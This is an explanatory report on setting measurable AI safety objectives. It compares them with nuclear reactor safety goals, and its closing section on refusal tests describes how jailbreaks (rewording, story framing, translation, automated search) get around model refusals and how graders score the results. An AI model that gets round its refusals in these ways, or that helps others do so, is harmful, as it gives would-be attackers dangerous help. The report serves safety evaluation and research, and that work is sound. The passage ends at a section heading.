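# Measurable safety objectives for AI models and their link to real-world harm

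## What a claim about bomb risk has to specify

A safety objective for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a stated condition that the model, or the system built around it, must meet to count as safe enough. Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have set such objectives for a few dangers, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test a model, they send it dangerous requests and count how often it answers, ask experts to grade the answers, or give volunteers a task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Each test produces a number about the model's output or about people's performance in a study. Companies run these tests because they are concerned about downstream harm, meaning deaths, injuries or damage in the world that follow from a model's use. The things that are easy to measure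 are only indirect evidence of that harm, and how indirect they are varies from test to test.

If a developer states, "This model does not increase the risk of someone building a bomb," nobody can test the claim, because it leaves out details. Two careful people could fill them in differently, reach opposite verdicts, and each be right about their own version. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a stricter template, in which an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of a stated size, X. This template specifies an actor, a harm and a size of increase, but not a period, place or baseline, all of which the paper goes on to discuss.

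### Filling in the blanks

"Someone" could mean a teenager with no training, a working chemist, a funded group or a state. A model might help the teenager a great deal and the chemist hardly at all. The risk also depends on how many such people there are and how willing they are to act, which are not properties of the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that misuse research has to look at the worst case, a determined bad actor, whereas most studies of people working with AI report the average gain for typical users.

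The word "bomb" is just as vague, since it covers both a home-made device and a nuclear weapon, and how a developer divides the category changes what any limit means. US regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million on the risk from each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues point out that the overall limit stayed about the same, because the three old limits add up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million. A developer who split bombs into thirty types and applied the same limit to each would allow up to thirty times as much total risk as one who applied that limit to all bombs combined.

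The developer's sentence covers building a bomb but leaves out the harm, which, accidents aside, occurs only if the bomb goes off. One reason to leave it out is that the chance of someone acquiring a weapon is usually easier to estimate than the number of deaths. But this makes it harder to choose an acceptable level, because that choice depends on what the weapon would do.

A limit also needs a unit of time and a territory. For the unit of time, aviation regulators use flight-hours. Twelve months would suit an AI company's business cycle but would miss weapons that take several years to develop. The territory probably has to be the whole world, since AI companies sell their services everywhere.

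Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at a chosen baseline, which is the situation without the model. A would-be bomb-maker without the new model still has libraries, search engines and other chatbots, and people disagree about which of these belong in the baseline. The developer has to state which baseline it chose. It also needs a rule on causation. The simplest is the but-for test from law, which counts a harm only if it would not have occurred without the model. On its own, this test includes very remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only harms that stem directly from an AI system's development, deployment or use.

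Release conditions are the terms on which people can use a model, from internal use at the company to published weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter a copy), and they can completely change a conclusion about bomb risk. A company can withdraw an online model within hours, but it cannot recall published weights. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also judged that users could get around or train away virtually all the safeguards of the time, and therefore wanted stricter limits for models with published weights. A test of the online service with its safeguards would not support a claim about the same model once its weights are published.

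A claim about bomb risk has to specify how large an increase counts, and whether that increase is absolute or relative. Equal relative increases can differ greatly in absolute terms: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Adjectives are too imprecise, even when they are defined. Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase as one that is greater than detectable, which gives evaluators a minimum, but that minimum depends on the size of the study. A study with a thousand participants can detect an effect that a study with thirty would miss, so the same model could exceed the minimum in one laboratory and stay under it in another. Finally, the claim has to specify whether only the best estimate must lie below the limit, or the top of the uncertainty range as well.

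With the blanks filled in using invented figures, the developer's claim might read: "In the twelve months after its release as a monitored online service, this model will add no more than one expected death worldwide from home-made explosive devices built by people without technical training, compared with the same people using search engines and the AI models already on the market. We are 95% confident of this." The wording is clumsy and the claim may be false, but it is now specific enough for someone to try to disprove it.

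### Expected harm

The phrase "expected death" needs a definition. Expected harm is the product of three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Write N for the attempts, p for the chance of success and h for the harm per success, with the subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with the model. The increase that the model causes is then

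N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀

A model can affect any of the three. More people may try because the project looks easier, each attempt may be more likely to succeed, and each success may do more damage. Most tests provide evidence about p, or a proxy for it, and leave the other two to judgement.

The formula works for a group of similar attackers using similar weapons. If the most skilled attackers also build the largest bombs, multiplying overall averages gives too low a figure, so the analyst has to calculate each group separately and add the results.

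The example below has two groups. All its figures are invented.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year | Successful attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombs, baseline | 100 | 5% | 2 | 10 | 5 a year |
| Small bombs, with the model | 110 | 6% | 2 | 13.2 | 6.6 a year |
| Large bombs, baseline | 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 500 years |
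| Large bombs, with the model | 2 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 6 | 1 in about 170 years |

For small bombs, the model adds 3.2 expected deaths a year. The ten extra attempts would add 1.0 at the old success rate, and the higher success rate would add 2.0 at the old number of attempts. The remaining 0.2 comes from the extra attempts also succeeding at the higher rate. A laboratory study that measured only the success rate, even perfectly, would therefore find 2.0 and miss more than a third of the increase.

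The model adds 4 expected deaths a year from large bombs, more than it adds from small ones, but this increase is very hard to observe. With the model in use, more than 99% of years would pass without a successful large attack, and the chance of a decade without one would be about 94%, against 98% at the baseline. Ten years without a large attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the model had not raised the risk. The small-bomb increase can be detected, but only slowly, because the yearly count of successful attacks varies by about two in either direction by chance, which is more than the 1.6 attacks the model adds.

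The example also shows that an uplift ratio doesn't measure deaths. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task, or on a stand-in for one, over the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues propose reporting it as a ratio, the performance with the model divided by the performance without it, so that different tasks can be compared. In the example, the ratio of success rates is 1.2 for small bombs and 3 for large ones. Their paper also advises researchers to make studies big enough to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and gives a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect. A threefold uplift would fall below that threshold, although in the invented figures it causes four additional deaths a year.

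The ratio also becomes infinite when people without the model never succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability, which seems right. But it doesn't help measure harm, because the ratio is infinite whether the chance of success rises from zero to one in a million or to one in two.

Not everyone treats risks with equal expected deaths as equally bad. Many regulators set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for events that kill many people at once. Reporting only the product of the three factors hides that distinction, so developers should report each factor alongside the product.

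### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and proxy measures

A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. In a well-known example from US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This threshold specifies the event, the unit of exposure and the maximum probability.

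AI companies have mostly written capability thresholds instead, which are limits defined by what a model can do. In a typical example from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily elicit that behaviour. The condition includes no probability or number of deaths. In the formula, it concerns p for one kind of attacker. A model could therefore cross the threshold without causing any deaths if no novice tries to build a weapon, and a model below the threshold could still raise N by making the project look easy.

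A capability is one kind of proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for the harm itself. Other proxies are closer to the harm or further from it. The amount of computation used to train a model is very easy to measure, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A score on a set of weapons questions is a closer proxy. Volunteers' success at a safe imitation of the dangerous task is closer still, but measuring it costs far more.

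Developers have a decent reason to rely on proxies. Past incidents are few, so risk estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, and two groups of experts may reach very different estimates. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. Somebody then has to show separately that staying under the capability threshold keeps the harm low. They also observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, much more than on how likely it was to do so.

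### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The discussion so far has used the word "harm" without examining it. Philosophers disagree about what harm is, and their disagreements matter for the bomb claim because any claim of an increase compares the actual world with one that nobody observes.

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the act not occurred. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formalizes this definition. It compares a person's actual outcome with the outcome she would have had under a default action, and counts only the cases where the default would have been better. The default action, such as giving a placebo or the usual standard of care, is the baseline.

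Their opening example shows why averages can mislead. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while treatment 1 harms none.

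An AI model could similarly help investigators prevent ten deaths a year and help attackers cause ten others. The developer could truthfully report no net increase in expected deaths, although ten people would die each year who would have lived without the model. A safety objective therefore has to state whether lives saved may offset lives lost.

The counterfactual account has trouble with cases where a second cause would have produced the same harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had not bombed them, but most people would still say that it harmed them. Similarly, if an attacker gets his instructions from a chatbot but would otherwise have found them through a search engine, then by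 the but-for test the chatbot made no difference.

Beckers and colleagues get round this in two steps. First, they let the analyst hold fixed some facts about what actually happened, in this case that the attacker never ran the search. Without the chatbot, there would then have been no instructions and no bomb, so the chatbot's answer counts as a cause. Second, they compare the victim's outcome with a default level of well-being, in this case that of a person going about an ordinary day. Her outcome is worse, so there was harm. People may dispute the default, but they consider this an advantage because it shows where the disagreement lies. They also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved concepts.

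A developer's model can help cause a particular death without adding any marginal risk.

A more recent objection concerns measurement. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Trials therefore show the average result of each option, but only give bounds on how many individuals would have done worse. They also construct a tuberculosis example in which pairwise comparisons of three options form a cycle. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A developer who compared each new model only with the previous one, by counting how many people came out worse off, could get the same kind of cycle.

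Their alternative compares average outcomes across the population. With the six possible outcomes scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, and the circle disappears. The expected-harm formula also works this way. It compares totals with and without the model, so it doesn't require knowing which victims would have lived. But like any average, it cannot distinguish between the two treatments described by Richens and colleagues. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps both kinds of information by defining a harm rate, the share of individuals whom one action leaves worse off than another, and a harm value, the size of the expected loss.

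### Writing the definition into a formal specification

If harm has a mathematical definition, an engineer might hope to prove that an AI system will not cause it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach of this kind with three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

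An appendix to the paper shows how such a specification could include harm, using the definition by Beckers and colleagues. An event causes harm if its outcome falls below the default utility and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For the bomb claim, the event would be the AI model answering a request, the alternative would be refusing it, and the bad outcome would be somebody's death.

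The definition leaves out how an answer leads to harm. To apply it, the verifier needs a world model that predicts who sends the request, what that person does with the answer, whether they obtain materials, whether anyone stops them, and how many people are nearby if nobody does. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even the rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. They call their definition of harm a starting point and say that using it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

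Advocates of using a world model have two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. The second is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

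For human behaviour, they also suggest that the world model list each person's possible actions without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers. For bombs, however, the list would have to include people misusing ordinary chemistry, and a system that had to be safe against every one of them would probably refuse to teach much of school chemistry.

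A weaker rule would forbid the AI only from giving advice that it believes to be harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) includes definitions of this type, which base harm on the AI's own internal model of the world. Such a rule would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, and those beliefs would have to be correct.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) avoids a general definition. The designers name a harmful event, and the system withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of that event by at least a set amount, compared with staying silent. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) For rare events, this is much like comparing the two probabilities by their ratio. In the invented example, the log-odds of success rise by about 1.1 for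 large bombs and 0.2 for small ones, regardless of the number of deaths. Severity matters only in the designers' choice of event. The prediction also still has to be good.

Formal guarantees look far more attainable when the property concerns a single device. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The engineer can prove this without predicting what terrorists would do. But the specification is then again a proxy for harm, and they warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that works well as an indicator may stop working once a system or a company starts to optimise for it.

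### Two tests for any safety objective

Raman and colleagues ask for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Published policies have often fallen short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reviewed one company's indicators and found most of them qualitative, with no clear link to particular evaluation tests.

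Expected harm should be lower if a model passes a test than if it fails, and someone should be able to give evidence for that. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that tests fall short of this when they end as soon as a model produces dangerous text, because they don't show whether a person could have used the text or found it elsewhere.

An objective can meet either standard without the other. Any two evaluators would reach the same verdict on "The model refuses at least 98 of these 100 requests," but that verdict by itself doesn't show how many deaths to expect. "The model does not add to severe risk" addresses the harm that matters, but evaluators can argue indefinitely about whether a model meets it. Even the long version of the bomb claim, with every blank filled, leaves some room for such arguments. Its wording is exact, but the number of attempts and their chance of success are still estimates,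 and if two evaluators' estimates of the number of attempts differ tenfold, their estimates of deaths will too.

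## Nuclear reactors: equipment limits derived from a limit on deaths

Engineers can use the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often a nuclear power plant's reactor core is likely to suffer severe damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a benchmark for that frequency and has published the steps that connect it to a limit on deaths among people living near the plant.

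For the first two decades of nuclear power, US regulators did not derive equipment limits from a limit on deaths. They made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection against them. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" Until 1975, nobody had a method for calculating the risk from light-water reactors, the type that makes up the US fleet. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission told the NRC to spell out its safety objectives. The agency did so in a 1986 policy statement, which it has not revised.

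### From a goal in words to an accident frequency

The 1986 statement sets two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. A plant cannot be tested against the word "significant" because the goals give no numerical threshold for it.

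The Commission therefore added two numerical health objectives. For the average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If nobody lives within a mile, the analyst must assume that one person does. These objectives specify the victim, the territory, the baseline and the size of the increase, which are most of the details missing from the bomb claim.

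The Commission chose the figure of 0.1% by judgement, because it considered this low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Engineers still cannot directly measure a neighbour's risk of death by examining a reactor, so the NRC uses two further limits that concern only the plant. Severe core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release should occur less than once in 100,000 years. This is a major escape of radioactive material from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, before people nearby have effectively evacuated.

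The health objective and the release limit fit together through one multiplication:

yearly risk of prompt death = large early releases per year × chance of death given such a release

By the NRC's figures, the limit on the yearly risk of accidental death is 5 in 10 million, which is 0.1% of a background accident risk of 5 in 10,000. A plant with one release in 100,000 years stays within that limit if the average person within a mile has no more than a 5% chance of dying when a release occurs. If the chance were 3%, the yearly risk would be 3 in 10 million. The same arithmetic applies to cancer deaths.

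| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per person per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health objective (0.1% of the background) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Limit on the plant, per year of operation | 1 large early release in 100,000 | 1 core damage accident in 10,000 |
| Highest average chance of death per accident that still meets the objective | 5% | 2% |

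The last row links the equipment to the deaths. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) describes how the agency derived this link by working backward from complete risk assessments of existing plants, which covered what the reactor would release, the weather, the number of people nearby and the emergency plans. The staff chose one release in 100,000 years because, on that evidence, it would meet the objective for prompt deaths without being much stricter than necessary. A designer can then calculate how often a release would escape containment, without also calculating the deaths it would cause. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, notes that comparing a plant directly with the health objectives takes considerably more work.

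An earlier attempt at a plant-level limit failed. The 1986 statement proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years, but didn't define the term. The staff tried defining it as a release that could kill at least one person off site. The Commission gave up on a definition after the staff found in 1993 that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, if a hypothetical release killed one of 1,000 residents, the average resident's chance of death would be 0.1%. One such release in a million years would give a yearly risk of 1 in a billion, which is 1/500 of the limit in the health objectives.

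The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had by then said that any lower-level limit should be consistent with the level above it but simpler, understandable to the public, and not so strict that it amounts to a new policy. The one-in-a-million guideline was simple, but the number was chosen before anyone had worked out what it would mean for the number of deaths.

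Even the successful derivation limits the risk to each individual but not the total number of deaths. At the cancer limit of 2 in a million a year, a plant with 1,000 people within ten miles would cause one expected death in 500 years, and a plant with a million people within ten miles would cause two every year, yet both would meet the objective. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed separate limits on total deaths, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once, but the 1986 objectives include neither.

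### How engineers estimate rare accidents

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the frequency of an accident that has hardly ever happened, by breaking it into events that happen more often. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside electricity. For each one, they trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. They then estimate the probability of every branch from equipment records, physical models and studies of human error.

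Take an invented plant that loses outside power once in ten years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew restores power in time on nine occasions out of ten. The frequency of core damage by this route is then

0.1 × (1/50 × 1/50) × 0.1 = 4 in a million per year

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a flood, also disables both of them on one occasion in 500, the frequency rises sixfold to about 24 in a million, even though each generator on its own is almost as reliable as before.

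Engineers add up the frequencies of all such routes to get the plant's core damage frequency, which they call a Level 1 result. At Level 2 they estimate how much radioactive material would escape, and at Level 3 they estimate where it would go and how many people it would kill.

This chain is credible mainly because engineers can check many of its parts separately. Generators fail often enough for operators to count the failures, and laboratories can test how metal behaves under heat and pressure. The plant also has a fixed design, and its operator doesn't choose the level of acceptable risk. By 1990 the NRC had reviewed a sample of plants and concluded that they did better than the health objectives required.

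### Weak points in the chain

The advisory committee warned the NRC in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". Some of the data vary or may not apply to the plant being studied, the physics of a melting core is only partly understood, and no list of the ways an accident could happen is complete. The last problem is the hardest to correct, because an omitted accident adds nothing to the calculated risk. In a later study of five plants, the NRC named several causes of failure that analysts had not recognized well in 1975, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps and faults that disable several systems at once.

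The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaigning organisation, collected examples of unstable risk estimates in a report first written some years earlier. The calculated accident risks of Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner, at first differed by a factor of 13, and after some recalculation by a factor of two. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system at plants designed by General Electric had performed much worse in practice than in the risk assessments. Discrepancies of this size matter much more when a plant's estimate is close to the limit than when it is a hundred times below it.

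The accident record offers only a rough check on these limits. A hundred reactors operating exactly at the NRC's limits would average one core damage accident a century and one large early release every thousand years. Commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by the time of the 2011 Fukushima Dai-ichi accident in Japan, and at least five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 3,000 reactor-years, or about three times the NRC's limit. The NRC regulated only the Three Mile Island reactor, and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the NRC. The tsunami also shows why analysts cannot treat failures at neighbouring reactors as independent.

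The health objectives also leave out contaminated land, because they cover only deaths. NRC staff observed in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how large the loss of land could be. After Fukushima, they offered the Commission an option that could have led to a separate policy on property damage, but in 2013 the Commission chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits instead. NRC staff have also pointed out that the safety goals don't address worker protection or safeguards.

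Because of these uncertainties, the Commission decided in 1990 that the numerical objectives should not serve as licensing requirements. Individual plants have to comply with the regulations, and the Commission uses the objectives to judge whether those regulations as a whole are strict enough. The equipment limits have more day-to-day influence. For example, if a plant's estimated frequency of large early releases is above one in 100,000 years, the NRC expects any change the operator proposes based on risk estimates to lower that frequency or leave it unchanged.

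### The rules for new reactors

When the NRC began writing rules for new types of reactor, its staff wanted to turn the health objectives into a legal test for the first time. According to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), the staff's draft of March 2023 required each applicant to show that its plant would meet them. The commissioners rejected this. One of them voted to let the applicant propose its own measure of risk, which could be the health objectives, the core damage frequency or a new measure the applicant could justify. White wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which had asked the NRC to replace the requirement. He objected that the requirement would in effect oblige every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where another method might show that the plant was safe.

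The resulting rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Its section *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires the analysis of risks to public health to include comprehensive risk measures. The applicant can base that analysis on a probabilistic risk assessment, other systematic evaluations or both, and must keep it up to date as the plant changes. The Commission has therefore kept the 1986 objectives as policy but declined its staff's plan to make them the test for a licence. An applicant who invents a new measure will have to show how it relates to deaths.

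Aviation regulators instead derived the limit in their certification guidance for large aircraft from the observed rate of serious accidents, about one per million flight-hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's own systems, which gave a target of one per ten million flight-hours for all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could each destroy it, and allowed each one a hundredth of the target, or one in a billion per flight-hour. The calculation needs no Level 3, because most people on board would die in such a crash. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can compare the overall target with actual accidents, which the NRC can hardly do for large releases.

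### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In Koessler and colleagues' proposal for AI, a capability threshold would correspond to the core damage limit and would be derived from a limit on risk. To set this threshold, an analyst could use probabilistic risk assessment, treating a person's decision to build a bomb as the starting event. The attempt might fail because the model refuses, the company's monitoring staff close the account, or the person misunderstands the answer, fails to obtain materials or attracts police attention. With a probability for each of these failures, the analyst could calculate expected harm in much the same way as core damage.

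The calculation is easy to set up for AI, but most of the numbers are missing. A reactor analyst can look up how often a type of generator fails to start. An AI company can send its model thousands of dangerous requests, but its testers choose those requests, so the share that gets through doesn't measure how often the safeguards would fail against real attackers. There is even less data for the later steps. Researchers have started to build quantitative models of AI harm, but there is no set of complete assessments from which to work backward, as the NRC did.

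AI models also lack a stable design. A reactor runs for decades, while a company may replace its leading model within months and change its safeguards even more often. The NRC acknowledged in its feasibility study that its core damage and release limits might not suit other types of reactor. Releases from those reactors could differ in size and timing, and few, if any, Level 3 assessments existed for them. Even so, different types of reactor have far more in common than a chatbot has with a system that can run laboratory software on its own. A capability threshold derived for one model would need to be checked again for its successor, and the check could easily take longer than the successor stays on the market.

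The most serious difference is that attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can try hundreds of phrasings and publish one that works, and the safeguard may then fail for everyone at once. In the invented power plant, a shared cause of failure raised the risk sixfold. Attackers look for such shared causes, so multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards could greatly underestimate the risk.

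Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with sabotage, which is a closer parallel to AI misuse than a burst pipe is. The 1986 policy allowed analysts to leave sabotage out of the comparison with the health objectives. The feasibility study proposed including it, but rating the frequency of attacks only on a qualitative scale because that frequency is unknown. Its numerical criteria applied to conditional risk, which is the estimated risk of death assuming that an attack has taken place and caused the expected damage to the plant.

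An AI developer could do the same by assuming that a determined novice has the model and is trying to build a bomb, then estimating the chance of success and the number of deaths. The developer would not have to guess how many people will try, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation. But without that number, the developer can't estimate deaths per year.

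## Refusal tests on bomb-making requests

The most common numerical safety objective for AI models is a low attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. For example, a developer might promise that its model will answer no more than 1% of requests for bomb-making instructions. Such tests are popular partly because they are cheap to run. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) could try a dozen ways of getting around a model's refusals on 313 requests, and grade every answer, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. The NRC derived its figures for reactors from a limit on deaths, but nobody derives a figure such as 1% this way, and working out what it implies about deaths takes many more steps.

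### How a refusal test works

The tester first collects requests that the model should refuse. Souly and colleagues found many faults in earlier collections. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions, so a model's response to that one question counted 24 times. Other sets included questions that no model could answer, such as a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, and questions that models readily answer because they are not really forbidden.

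Souly and colleagues limited their own set to questions that someone with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour. This makes the answers easy to grade and safe to publish, but a model that answers these questions adds little to what a search engine already offers. A high attack success rate on this set shows that the model's refusals are weak, but it is almost no evidence of marginal risk.

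Modern models refuse most plainly worded requests of this kind, so testers also try jailbreaks, which present a request in a way that gets around the refusal. A jailbreak can reword the request, place it in a story, translate it, or use a second AI model to search for wording that works. A grader then decides whether each response counts as a success. The grader can be a person, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another AI model with written instructions.

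Testers often count a request as successful if any of several attempts succeeds, so the number of attempts they allow affects the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two jailbreaks on a small open model. A rewording method allowed up to 25 responses per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while a story-based method allowed one response succeeded on 32%. The researchers also tested both methods with up to five responses per request, cutting the rewording method from five separate searches to one. The rewording method's success rate fell to 16%, and the story-based method's rose to 66%.

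Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between rates that measure different things or measure them badly. If one developer reports a rate of 2% and another reports 5%, the first developer's model may be safer, or that developer may have allowed fewer attempts in its test.

### What counts as a harmful answer

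An earlier study reported a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 for a jailbreak that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its example was a cut-off response that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment and read the full responses, they found nothing anyone could use to make explosives.

Their own grader, an AI model with written instructions, gives each response a score between 0 and 1:

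score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings each run from 0 to 1. A menacing answer that is too vague to use therefore scores close to zero, the same as a refusal. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 responses by hand to check the grader. On the same scale, a program that looked only for stock refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while the new grader overstated it by 0.01.

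OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags offensive or dangerous text, made the opposite error. On responses that the labellers rated as at least partly harmful, its scores were off by 0.76 on average, almost always too low. An answer that helps a criminal can be calm and factual, so a tool that looks for unpleasant language may pass it.

The choice of grader still greatly affects the measured attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages and sent them to three small open models. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI grader that followed the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers also examined the 50 responses from one model that a scoring program had rated most harmful, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

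Graders miss some harmful answers because the requests look innocent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes cases from 2026 in which Anthropic, which develops Claude, closed the accounts of scientists who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. One of them wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying the chikungunya virus. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists meant any harm, since someone developing a vaccine could ask the same questions. A bomb-maker could similarly ask about chemistry one ordinary question at a time. A refusal test made up of blatant requests cannot detect this kind of help.

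### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and a bomb-maker with wrong instructions is less likely to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model less competent. They tried 37 jailbreaks on a model that had no safety training, so that any change in its answers had to come from a change in ability. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks added. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

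Checking the accuracy of bomb instructions is difficult, and few researchers would want to publish the results. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They then bypassed the refusals and graded the answers. Accuracy fell consistently, by up to 92%. A developer could use this evidence to argue that an attacker who bypassed the refusals would often get poor advice.

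That argument is now much weaker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. The researchers expect later models to lose even less, and they advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

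Their method favoured the attacker, since for each jailbreak they reported the best result from ten ways of asking the question. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than guiding somebody through a long project. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. Still, all the researchers work for Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Only trials with human participants can test whether a person could use an accurate answer.

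### No failures in 1,000 requests

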